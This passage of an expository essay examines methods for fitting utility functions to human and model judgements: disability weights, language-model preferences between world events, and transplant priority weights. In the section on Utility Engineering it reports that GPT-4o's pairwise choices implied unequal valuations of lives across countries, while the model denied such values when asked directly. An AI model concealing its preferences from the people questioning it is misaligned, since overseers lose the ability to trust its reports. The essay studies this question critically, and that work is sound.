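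In the first row, both models do little better than guessing. Training on amounts improves the results for the responses that matter more and worsens them for style, as it should if style matters less. The paper describes the last row as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is only two percentage points, and the table gives no margins of error. The gains also depend heavily on the regularisation. In the second row, the advantage is 4 points with β at 0.1 but 28 points with β at 0.01.

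Whitfill and Slocum also report that a model trained on amounts predicts held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This shows that the amounts are not pure noise, but not that they measure value, because the held-out amounts also contain the labelers' habits, such as any tendency to offer too much for long responses.

### Errors that don't average out

When different people checked the same pairs, they agreed about 67% of the time. Averaging helps if such disagreements come from independent errors. If a person's ratios are typically wrong by a factor of ten, equally often too high and too low, the geometric mean of six independent answers will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.6. One commenter on Sempere's exercise suggested asking the same person about the same pair several times. For one person's utility function, that would work better than averaging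 the answers of six people who may want different things.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every answer in the same way. If the true ratios are 2, 10 and 20, someone who exaggerates by squaring every ratio would say 4, 100 and 400. The first two answers still multiply to give the third, so the consistency ratio is zero. Moorhouse and Leech may disagree about research, or Leech may use larger numbers for the same judgements. Raising all of Moorhouse's ratios to the power of 2.5 would give roughly Leech's range. Asking more ratio questions about the same documents can't show which explanation is right.

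Money is a familiar scale, but a dollar means less to a rich labeler than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. If one person offers $1, $2 and $10 for three improvements and another offers $0.10, $0.20 and $1, their answers become identical. This corrects for income if the second person is simply poorer, but it removes a real difference if she has the same income and cares less about all three improvements. This matters less for a single person's utility function, because its unit is arbitrary.

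Even for one person, an extra dollar may not always be worth the same amount, but the proof that willingness to pay identifies the best model assumes that it is. This assumption is reasonable for a few dollars spent on chatbot answers. It fails if she would give everything she owns to keep her right hand, as she might. She couldn't offer more to keep both hands, so the amounts would imply that the second hand is worth nothing to her.

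The labelers didn't have to pay, so they could also name any amount they liked. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that hypothetical and real offers don't differ greatly. Exaggeration would do no harm if it doubled every amount, but people may exaggerate more for some improvements than for others, for example because offering a lot for safe medical advice sounds responsible.

People also often offer similar amounts of money for very different quantities. Someone might offer 80 euros to save 2,000 birds and 90 euros to save 200,000. Perhaps she is paying mainly to feel that she has helped, in which case the amounts accurately reflect what she wants. But if she thinks every bird matters equally, the second amount should be 100 times the first, as long as she can afford it. Asking a thousand people like her would only measure the ten-euro gap more precisely.

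Shrinking the weights, the other standard remedy for noise, can even make such errors worse. It pulls the numbers closer together, which helps if people exaggerate differences. The right amount of shrinking would turn 4, 100 and 400 back into 2, 10 and 20, but the analyst can't find that amount by testing on held-out answers, because the person exaggerates those too. For the birds, a penalty that halves the gap between 80 and 90 euros gives 82.50 and 87.50, which is even further from the hundredfold difference she would endorse.

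## Health states and world events: scores from simple choices

When people state ratios or amounts, their answers reflect their habits with numbers, such as exaggerating every difference. An analyst can avoid this by asking only which of two options is better and estimating the gaps between options from how consistently respondents choose. The Global Burden of Disease study does this with people's judgements about illness, and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does it with language models' choices between world events.

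### Which person is healthier?

The Global Burden of Disease study adds up the health people lose to disease and injury worldwide. To compare years of blindness with years lost to early death, it gives every condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). If 1,000 people live for a year with a condition whose weight is 0.2, the study counts 200 lost years. A small group of health professionals set the original weights in the 1990s. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) replaced them with weights based on the judgements of the general public.

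Interviewers questioned 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered online. For each question, respondents read brief descriptions of two people's symptoms and limitations, usually without the name of the disease, and chose the healthier person. In the household surveys, each respondent compared 15 randomly drawn pairs from a pool of 108 health states. The online survey covered all 220 states in the study. Together the surveys produced 379,492 answers.

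Salomon and colleagues turned the answers into scores using probit regression, which here amounts to a Thurstone model with the same spread for every state. If 84% of respondents call one person healthier, the two states are 1 point apart. A 60% majority puts them 0.25 apart, and an even split gives them the same score. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) explain in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* that people are more likely to agree about which of two states is healthier when the losses of health differ more.

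### Anchoring the scale

The probit scores have no natural zero or unit, so they don't measure what share of a healthy year a blind person loses. To place them between 0 and 1, the researchers asked some online respondents a harder question about 30 of the states. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) describe the question in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, for which they reused the online survey in Europe. Respondents compare two health programmes and say which did more good. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and the other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong illness that isn't fatal. If people are evenly split when the second number is 5,000, one death counts as much as five cases of the lifelong illness, so that illness has a weight of 0.2.

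Salomon and colleagues then converted each weight w from these questions to its log odds, ln(w / (1 − w)), and fitted a straight line between the probit scores and the converted weights. The conversion keeps weights between 0 and 1, but it largely determines the weights of mild conditions. Suppose the programme questions give weights of 0.5 and 0.1 to two states that are 1 point apart. Their odds are 1 and 1/9, so each further point divides the odds by nine. A state 1 point milder than the second gets a weight of 0.012, and a state 2 points milder gets 0.0014. A straight line through the unconverted weights would give the first of these milder states an impossible weight of −0.3, but that doesn't show that 0.012 is correct.

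The numbers in the programme questions correspond to weights between 0.1 and 0.67, but 58 of the 220 published weights are below 0.05. Those 58 depend heavily on extending the line to conditions much milder than the questions can measure well.

The anchor also failed when Haagsma and colleagues tried it on ordinary internet users in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Raising the number of prevented illnesses from 1,500 to 10,000 should have persuaded many people to switch to the second programme, but it raised that programme's share by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the illness also made little difference. One would expect both results if many people answered at random.

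Salomon and colleagues therefore kept the 2010 anchor when they updated the weights in 2015. It comes from volunteers in an online survey in which 93% of respondents had higher education, and the household surveys didn't include the programme questions. A later Dutch study, *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, took its scale from the 2013 weights and didn't ask its own respondents to compare illness with death. According to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, the 2021 edition of the global study still used weights from these surveys. So tens of thousands of people have helped to order the health states, but a much smaller and unusual group determined how bad they are compared with death.

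### What a few words can change

The table shows some of the resulting weights.

| Health state | 2010 weight | 2013 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mild anaemia | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Infertility (primary) | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Profound intellectual disability | 0.157 | 0.200 |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 0.187 |
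| Migraine | 0.433 | 0.441 |
| Severe multiple sclerosis | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.756 | 0.778 |

Adding the 30,660 European respondents to the sample barely changed most weights. The large changes for hearing loss and spinal injury came from new descriptions. The old descriptions left out the difficulty of communicating and relating to other people for complete hearing loss, and incontinence for spinal injury. For a million deaf people, the new wording raises the loss from 33,000 to 215,000 years of healthy life per year.

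The 2010 study gave complete hearing loss a 95% uncertainty interval of 0.020 to 0.052, and the revised weight is four times the upper end. The study calculated the interval by resampling the answers, so it measured how much the weight would vary with other answers to the same question, but not how much it would change with a better question. Fitting a utility function to described outcomes has the same problem, because people compare the descriptions, and a short description leaves out most of what an outcome would involve.

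How long the states lasted and their order on the screen mattered little. Salomon and colleagues asked some people to imagine that both health states in a pair lasted a week, and others that both lasted for life. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98. In a European survey, people who saw the same pair twice chose the same state 75% of the time when the order on the screen stayed the same, and 73% when it was reversed.

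### How much did the countries agree?

Salomon and colleagues compared the scores from each survey with those from all the surveys combined. The correlation was at least 0.9 everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. They took this as strong evidence against the common view that judgements about disability vary widely between cultures.

Comparing each survey with the pooled scores somewhat overstates agreement, because the pool includes that survey's own answers. In Haagsma's data, the Dutch scores correlated at 0.94 with the pooled scores and the Italian scores at 0.97, but the Dutch and Italian scores correlated with each other at only 0.86. Scores from Tanzania, where respondents had the least education, correlated at 0.89 with those from the online survey.

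A correlation of 0.89 is also compatible with a lot of disagreement. Suppose the states are spread evenly along a scale, and two countries agree on which states belong in the mildest, middle and most severe thirds but place them at random within each third. Their scores would still correlate at about 0.89. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that the overall pattern could hide differences over particular conditions, and that short descriptions may have made people look more alike than they are.

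Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* found a high correlation with the earlier studies in four European countries, but slightly lower weights than in 2010. For *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (2016), Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues asked residents of Lavender Hill, a poor community in Cape Town, to compare pairs of health states. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, the resulting weights differed significantly from the 2010 set.

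### Nord's criticism

Soon after the 2010 weights appeared, the health economist Erik Nord objected in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010* (2013) that "health", as a single quantity for ranking every condition, has no clear meaning. He expects people to judge conditions they associate with being ill differently from disabilities. A man who has used a wheelchair for years may be in excellent health in the everyday sense, unlike a man with acute back pain. Consistent with this, the 2010 weight for acute low back pain is 0.269, nearly six times the weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck.

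That difference disappeared once the description of the spinal injury mentioned incontinence. The injury's weight rose to 0.296, slightly above the 0.272 for comparable back pain, so the incomplete description explains this case better than the word "healthier" does. But Haagsma and colleagues accept that the word may explain why profound intellectual disability still gets a lower weight than back pain. They also suggest the descriptions were too short.

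Nord also writes that the researchers neither validated the step from simple choices to weights nor explained it well enough for readers to judge whether the results are plausible. This is a serious objection because the ratios between weights are supposed to be meaningful: two years with a condition weighted 0.4 should mean the same loss of health as four years with a condition weighted 0.2. Respondents to the paired comparisons made no such judgements, and the programme questions that might have confirmed the ratios produced poor data in Europe.

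Salomon and colleagues chose to measure health rather than welfare, which is how well a person's life goes overall. They expected judgements about health to vary less between societies, because welfare also depends on things such as insurance and family support. They suggest that this choice may partly explain why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the older study to about 0.20. This is a reasonable defence if the goal is to count lost health, but weights that measure only health are not a utility function. A couple who desperately want children may agree that infertility leaves them almost perfectly healthy, yet would still give up a great deal to be rid of it.

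Answers can also reflect values that the question didn't ask about. Unlike the others, the descriptions of drug addiction named a cause, drug use, and their weights were higher than in earlier studies. Salomon and colleagues suspect that some respondents were expressing moral disapproval. *Assesment and review* (2013), a blog post that endorses Nord's article, quotes his closing question of whether a measure based on values should represent personal welfare or what society wants to prioritise. The same pairwise method could measure either, but the analyst would have to ask a different question for each.

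### Language models choosing between events

Mazeika and colleagues ask language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. Their results test whether the fitting method works on a large and varied set of outcomes, but provide no direct evidence about human values.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models, which had to reply with only "A" or "B". They presented every pair in both orders and combined the answers into the share of choices that each outcome won.

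The Thurstone model they fitted is more flexible than the probit regression for disability weights because it gives each outcome its own spread as well as its own score. Suppose two outcomes are 1 point apart. If the spread of the difference between them is 1, the better outcome wins 84% of the time. If one outcome is vague, so that answers about it vary a lot and the spread is 3, the better one wins only 63% of the time. A probit regression with a common spread of 1 would treat 63% as a gap of 0.33. Separate spreads can account for the inconsistency through a larger spread for the vague outcome, provided its comparisons with other outcomes are similarly inconsistent.

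### Which pairs to ask about

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly in both orders for every model. Mazeika and colleagues choose the pairs as they go:

1. Start with a random network of pairs that covers the outcomes.
2. Ask the model about these pairs and fit the scores.
3. Find pairs with close scores or with outcomes that have appeared in few comparisons.
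4. Ask about those pairs, add the answers and fit the scores again, until the budget for questions runs out.

They report that this produces more accurate scores than asking the same number of questions about random pairs. Close pairs are useful because their answers are hard to predict. Under Bradley–Terry, one answer about an evenly matched pair improves the estimate of the gap between its two scores as much as 25 answers about a pair that splits 99 to 1. With Thurstone's curve and a fixed spread, the figure is about nine.

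But asking only about close pairs would measure long distances badly. If each outcome in a list of 500 were compared only with its neighbours, the errors in the 499 gaps would add up. If those errors were independent and equal in size, the error in the distance from top to bottom would be about 22 times the error in a single gap. The random pairs at the start help because many of them connect distant outcomes. They can also reveal circular preferences, which the merge sort in Sempere's application could not.

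The choice of pairs affects the measured accuracy as well as the fit. Most random pairs contain outcomes of clearly different value, so the preferred outcome is easy to predict. If the analyst holds out close pairs instead, predictions from the same scores will be wrong more often. Accuracy figures are therefore comparable only when the held-out pairs were chosen the same way.

The disability surveys mostly used random pairs. Haagsma and colleagues followed half of the adaptive rule by favoring states that had appeared least often. They didn't select pairs for having close scores, which would have required fitting the scores during the survey.

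### Do the models' scores mean anything?

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted scores on held-out comparisons. The scores predicted the winners more accurately for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would form a circle, but for the largest models fewer than 1% did.

Both results concern the order of the outcomes. Lotteries are a better test of the distances between scores, since an even chance of two outcomes should score halfway between them. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' choices to fit scores to such lotteries, then compared these with the average scores of the prizes. The error shrank as models got larger, including for events with unstated chances, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, which should score about as much as the average over the possible candidates.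 This suggests that the distances contain real information, at least for the larger models, though a capable model may also have learned from its training text how a consistent person would answer.

The researchers also trained a linear formula to predict each outcome's score and spread from the model's internal activity while it processed the description. For larger models, this formula predicted choices almost as well as the separately fitted scores. Unlike a table of 500 scores, it can also score a new outcome.

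The most striking results are exchange rates between lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

These exchange rates are very sensitive to how much the model's scores depend on the number of lives. Suppose a tenfold increase in lives raises the score by 0.5, and Japanese lives score 0.5 higher than the same number of American lives. The exchange rate is then 10 American lives to 1 Japanese life. If a tenfold increase raises the score by only 0.25, the same gap gives a rate of 100 to 1. So if quantity has little effect on a model's scores, its exchange rates will appear extreme even when its preference between countries is slight. People's answers often show a similar insensitivity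 to quantity when they are asked to pay to save birds.

### Rewording and reordering

Larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison. But Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, when asked directly, may deny valuing one country's people above another's. They conclude that the pairwise choices reveal values that the direct answer hides. It is equally possible that the model has no settled view and the question's format produces one. The comparisons alone don't distinguish these explanations, since both predict consistent answers to questions in the format used to fit the scores.

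In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted score in just over 60% of cases. That is well above chance when there are many options, but the scores still don't predict a large share of choices once the format changes.

Showing each pair in both orders prevents a habit of choosing the first option from favouring any particular outcome, but the habit still pulls the fitted utilities closer together. If a model always replies "A", each outcome wins exactly half its comparisons, and the fit gives a parrot and a world war the same utility. A weaker habit has a smaller effect. If a model replies "A" to half the questions regardless of their content and chooses the outcome it strongly prefers in the other half, the preferred outcome wins 75% of the time, and the strong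 preference becomes a gap of only 0.67. To detect the habit, the analyst has to look at the two orders separately before averaging them.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to improve a model's preferences by modifying it to match a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who discuss a political question and try to reach a judgement. To simulate one, the researchers drew profiles of citizens from United States census data and collected preferences for each simulated citizen. They report that the change reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new scenarios.

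The experiment runs the method in the opposite direction, from a set of comparisons to a system that acts on them. But a match with the simulated assembly shows only that one can move a model's choices towards a chosen target. Only real citizens could show whether that target resembles what they would decide after talking to each other. The success on new scenarios has the same limit, because it means that the model continued to agree with the simulation.

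### When a split doesn't mean a small gap

Both projects treat disagreement or inconsistency as a sign that two options are close in value. Suppose 60% of answers say that deafness is worse than blindness. The probit gap is 0.25, but there are several ways to get there:

- Everyone finds the two about equally bad and says "deafness" 60% of the time.
- Sixty people in a hundred are certain that deafness is far worse, and forty are certain that blindness is.
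- One person in five reads the question and finds deafness far worse, while the rest click at random.

Only the first group thinks the gap is small. Asking each person the same question twice would help tell the three groups apart. If each person's two answers are independent, the waverers repeat their choice 52% of the time, the divided group always does, and the group with random clickers does so 60% of the time. The retests in the disability surveys found 71% agreement overall, but this figure averages over easy and hard pairs, so it can't show which explanation is right for a given pair.

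Treating a divided population as indifferent may be an acceptable compromise in public health, but it is harder to justify in a utility function for one person. A pianist might find deafness far worse whenever she thinks about her work, and blindness far worse whenever she thinks about her children's faces. If she is asked often enough, her answers will split evenly and the fit will give both conditions the same score. Fitting a separate spread for each outcome won't necessarily help if her conflict concerns only these two. An AI that relies on the scores would have no reason to ask her which risk to reduce first, although that is one of the hardest choices she could face.

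## Organ transplants: priority weights from public judgements

Scores fitted to simple choices can also help decide who gets treated. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked lay people to choose between kidney patients, then simulated an exchange that used the resulting scores.

Many people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that give the most patients a kidney. Several sets of swaps often tie for the most transplants, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Most exchanges already attach weights to possible transplants, but a committee often sets these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way.

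### Eight patients

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which attributes should count. Age came up 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. Having dependents came fourth with 18 mentions, and the researchers left it out.

They gave each of the three remaining attributes two values, which makes eight possible patients. Another 289 people then each chose between the patients in all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

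| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Chosen | Score fitted directly | Score from attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
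| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

These are Bradley–Terry scores in ratio form, and their logarithms are the utilities in the earlier formula. The chance that someone picks the first patient over the second is 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81%.

The last column comes from a simpler model with one weight per attribute. Cancer multiplies a patient's score by 0.291, heavy drinking by 0.132 and being 70 by 0.089. (The paper appears to print this column in the wrong order. The numbers fit the model only if some neighbouring rows are swapped, so this table swaps them.) The three weights reproduce the ranking of the direct fit and come close to its scores, so a weighted sum describes the pooled answers well, though it may describe individual participants' answers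 badly.

### Breaking ties

The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. The ratio only reflects how rarely people preferred the second. The researchers also never asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients. Their algorithm therefore finds the largest possible number of transplants first, and uses the scores only to choose among solutions with that number.

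They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores. About 61.7% of pairs were matched either way. Every type of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them, patients of the highest-scoring type were matched nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type. The scores almost exclusively affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs had similarly high chances under both algorithms.

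The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. This can change a decision. Suppose the exchange can save either the top and bottom patients in the table or two patients of the second type. With the fitted scores, the first option has the higher total, 1.003 against 0.472. With the nearly equal numbers, the second does, 1.998 against 1.993. Yet the simulated exchange matched each type about as often with either set of numbers, so a ranking of the eight patients would have been enough for breaking ties.

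### Narrowing down the weights

With only eight patients, researchers can ask about every pair. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) needed a different approach because its six attributes could take any value on a scale.

They also object to asking people to choose between patients, because they say this confuses the means of an allocation system with its ends. They instead had participants compare the overall results of two systems. In one example, the second system gains more years of life per donor heart and keeps more people alive on the waiting list, but gives fewer transplants to patients from disadvantaged communities. A computer can then search for an allocation policy that produces the results people want.

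Zilberstein and colleagues assume a linear utility function, a weighted sum of the six results. They scale each result from 0 to 1 and use nonnegative weights that sum to 1. They prove that without a restriction like this, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

Their method uses cutting planes, which are easiest to follow with two attributes. Let w be the weight on years of life gained, so that the weight on waiting-list survival is 1 − w. Suppose system A is 0.3 better on years of life and system B is 0.3 better on survival. Then A is better overall if 0.3w > 0.3(1 − w), or w > 0.5. If the participant picks A, the algorithm discards every weight below 0.5 and asks a question that splits the remaining weights.

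| A's lead in years of life | B's lead in survival | A is better if w is above | Answer | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | B | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | A | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Every answer halves the range, so after five answers it is 0.03 wide. With six attributes, the possible weights fill a five-dimensional region, and each answer cuts off part of it along a flat boundary. The algorithm chooses questions whose boundary passes through a central point of the region, in the direction where the weights are least certain. Because this procedure can stall, a second phase begins after at most 30 questions. In this phase, the participant sorts samples from a long list of candidate weightings, and the algorithm discards those that can no longer be the best.

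People sometimes answer close questions wrongly, so the algorithm rules out slightly fewer weightings than the answer implies. If a participant chooses A, the algorithm keeps every weighting under which A is at most a small amount δ worse than B. The study used δ = 0.01, so the first answer in the table rules out weights below 0.483 instead of 0.5.

This protects against mistakes between options of nearly equal value, but not against larger mistakes. If the participant's true weight is 0.3, A is worse by 0.12. If she clicks on A by accident, the algorithm permanently discards her true weight. A Bradley–Terry fit would let later answers outweigh the mistake.

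### How many questions are needed?

A counting argument gives a minimum. Each question allows three answers (A, B or too close to call), so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different sets of answers. An algorithm can't distinguish more weightings than that. For d attributes and a permitted error of ε, there are roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) weightings to distinguish, which gives

Q ≥ (d − 1) · log₃(1/ε)

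apart from a constant. With six attributes and an error of 0.05, this is about 14 questions. The participants needed 40 on average, with a range from 17 to 74.

The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that randomly drawn comparisons can be enough to predict answers to further questions from the same source but not to recover the weights, even if nobody makes a mistake. In the two-attribute example, suppose every question has its dividing line below 0.5 or above 0.8. A participant whose weight is 0.6 would then give the same answers as one whose weight is 0.7, and held-out questions from the same source would not distinguish them. An algorithm that chooses its own questions can tell them apart by asking one with a dividing line at 0.65. Ge and colleagues show that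 this approach works even with noisy answers. For moral questions, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that the benefit of letting the algorithm choose also depends on the assumed form of the person's preferences and on how much her answers vary.

### Results for heart transplants

Twenty-six people completed the heart study, more than half of them with doctorates. Another 22 gave up, after eight questions on average. The mean weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, 0.10 for transplants to biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 for transplants to socio-economically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 for shorter transport distances. The weights varied a lot between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for waiting-list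 survival, for example.

Each participant then answered ten random test questions. Their fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding questions the participants found too close to call. Forgiving wrong predictions when the two scores differ by less than 0.1 raises the second figure to 94%, but a large enough margin would raise it to 100% for any set of weights.

Zilberstein and colleagues also gave participants' answers and written explanations to language models, in case people followed rules that a weighted sum misses. On the 130 test questions from the 13 people who had written explanations, the best language model got 103 right and the fitted weights got 107. This is mild evidence for the weighted sum. They didn't test equal weights, which often did as well as fitted ones in Dawes's studies.

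Finally, they averaged the participants' weights, trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility, and simulated the policy on US records from April to December 2019.

| Policy | Years of life gained per heart | Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | Miles per heart | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.308 |
| Most years of life first | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.430 |
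| Trained on the fitted weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.441 |
| Best possible with hindsight | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 0.466 |

The trained policy reaches 95% of the best possible utility, against 66% for the current rules. But the rule in the second row, which always picks the patient with the most predicted years to gain, achieves more than 90% of that improvement without a survey. The main visible effect of the fitted weights is a higher transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities. Because the last column measures success with the same weights that the researchers used to train the policy, it can show that the training worked but not that the weights are right.

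### Asking the same people again

Using the margin δ means assuming that each person has fixed weights and occasionally misjudges a close call. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) checked how steady people's answers are by asking them to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their attributes in a new order.

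In the larger of the two studies, 52 people each answered at least 300 questions. They gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but departed from it 12 to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided the group. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These figures overstate how consistent people are, because even someone who answers at random departs from her more common choice less than half the time. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same person to the same divisive question would differ about one time in five.

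Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with eight attributes and 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, and did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs.

Carelessness probably explains only a small part of this. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. For one pair, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and usual answers took 9.1 seconds.

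Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and found that people changed their answers to repeated questions more often when the two patients had similar scores. This is partly circular, because the fit included the repeated questions, and answering a question inconsistently pulls the two patients' fitted scores together. Keswani and colleagues left the repeated questions out of the fit and still found the same pattern.

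### Changes in the weights

Some people may have changed how they decide. Keswani and colleagues fitted separate weights to each session and divided participants into four groups by how steady their answers and fitted weights were. In the two groups with steady answers, people relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on.

There are at least two explanations. Participants may have become tired and stopped reading everything, which would make their earlier answers better evidence of what they value. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The sessions took place on different days, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off, but boredom with the survey could have lasted. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, because choices don't include the reasons for a change.

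The 153 people whose answers and weights were both unsteady were the hardest to predict. Models trained on each person's own data had error rates 11 to 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the others. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for this group increased over time in three of four cases. The researchers drew the lines between steady and unsteady at the median, so the size of the group doesn't show that such people are common.

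Fitted weights can also change between sessions when a person's preferences stay the same. Boerstler and colleagues created an artificial chooser that always favours the patient who has waited longer, breaks ties in favour of the one with more elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. They fitted a separate model to each session's answers. For real people, models from different sessions agreed on 83% of all possible pairs. For the artificial chooser, they agreed on only 89%. So 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement for real people could arise without any change in their preferences.

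One reason is that 60 answers contain limited information. Another is that a weighted sum does not easily represent a strict order of priorities. Because each attribute has only a few possible values, very unequal weights could reproduce the artificial chooser's rule, but a penalty on large weights makes them harder to learn.

### Why regularisation treats all changes alike

Three hypothetical people each answer 20 questions. In every question, one patient has two children and the other has waited four years longer. The two patients are otherwise identical, but the years of life they would gain vary from question to question. Each person favours the parent 16 times and the other patient four times.

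| Person | The four exceptions | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | She was distracted and clicked on the wrong patient. | Parents should always come first. |
| Tom | They were his first four answers, before he had thought about the children. | Parents should always come first, as he now sees it. |
| Clara | In these questions, both patients would gain only five years. | Parents should come first only if they would live long enough to raise their children. |

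The years of life gained are the same for both patients in a question, so they cancel out in a weighted sum, and the model treats each person's 20 answers as answers to the same question. A Bradley–Terry fit uses only the count of 16 to 4, which gives all three people a gap of ln(16/4), or 1.39. Adding the penalty of half the squared gap from the earlier example shrinks the gap to 1.08 and lowers the predicted chance of choosing the parent from 80% to 75%. A heavier penalty would move all three estimates closer to indifference, although none of the three people is indifferent.

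**The penalty can't distinguish a slip from a lesson or a rule, because the three produce the same data once the model has left out when and under what conditions each answer was given.**

Each case needs a different correction. Giving recent answers more weight would suit Tom, but it would be a mistake for someone who had become bored. A fit that tolerates occasional wrong answers would suit Maya. Clara's model needs an extra term for the combination of children and years gained. But eight attributes form 28 pairs, and 60 answers are too few to estimate 28 extra weights reliably. A penalty heavy enough to suppress chance patterns may also suppress Clara's rule.

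Held-out answers can help with Clara if the analyst thinks to include the right combination, and with Tom if the analyst trains on early answers and tests on later ones. But better predictions of Tom's later answers don't show that those answers should count. Counting them is a normative assumption, like Armstrong's choice of which mental contrasts to treat as preferences. Clara could probably state her rule in one sentence, so it may be easier to show people their contradictory answers and ask about them, as Keswani and colleagues suggest for some participants.

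### For and against public weights

The United States already ranks candidates for lung transplants by a weighted sum, according to Zilberstein and colleagues. The system's designers used the analytic hierarchy process, with an exercise open to anyone, to find out how important people consider attributes such as blood type and distance.

One argument for such weights is that people can inspect and challenge them. Anyone who reads the kidney scores can see that having five drinks a day lowers a patient's priority more than skin cancer in remission does. Someone who thinks this is unfair can change the weight, run the simulation again and see which patients gain or lose. This is harder when a committee sets the weights in private. Freedman and colleagues add that using only attributes most people accept keeps race out of the model, although they admit that subtler biases may remain.

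But lay people's choices combine their values with their beliefs about medicine. A participant who passes over the patient with skin cancer may think he will die soon. If a doctor told her his prognosis was good, she might choose him, even though her values hadn't changed. Freedman and colleagues therefore want participants to have access to expert advice, and don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

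The choice of attributes also limits what people can challenge. Freedman and colleagues had mentioned age as an example in their first survey, which probably helped it top the list. They dropped dependents as an attribute before anyone compared patients, so a participant who thought parents should come first could not express this in any of the 28 choices.

Comparing whole systems, as in the heart study, spares participants some medical guesswork because they see the predicted results. But the researchers and clinical experts chose which six results to show, so someone who thinks it is wrong to count a patient's past drinking against him can't express that view by choosing between average years of life and average miles.

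## Reward models: neural networks fitted to human comparisons

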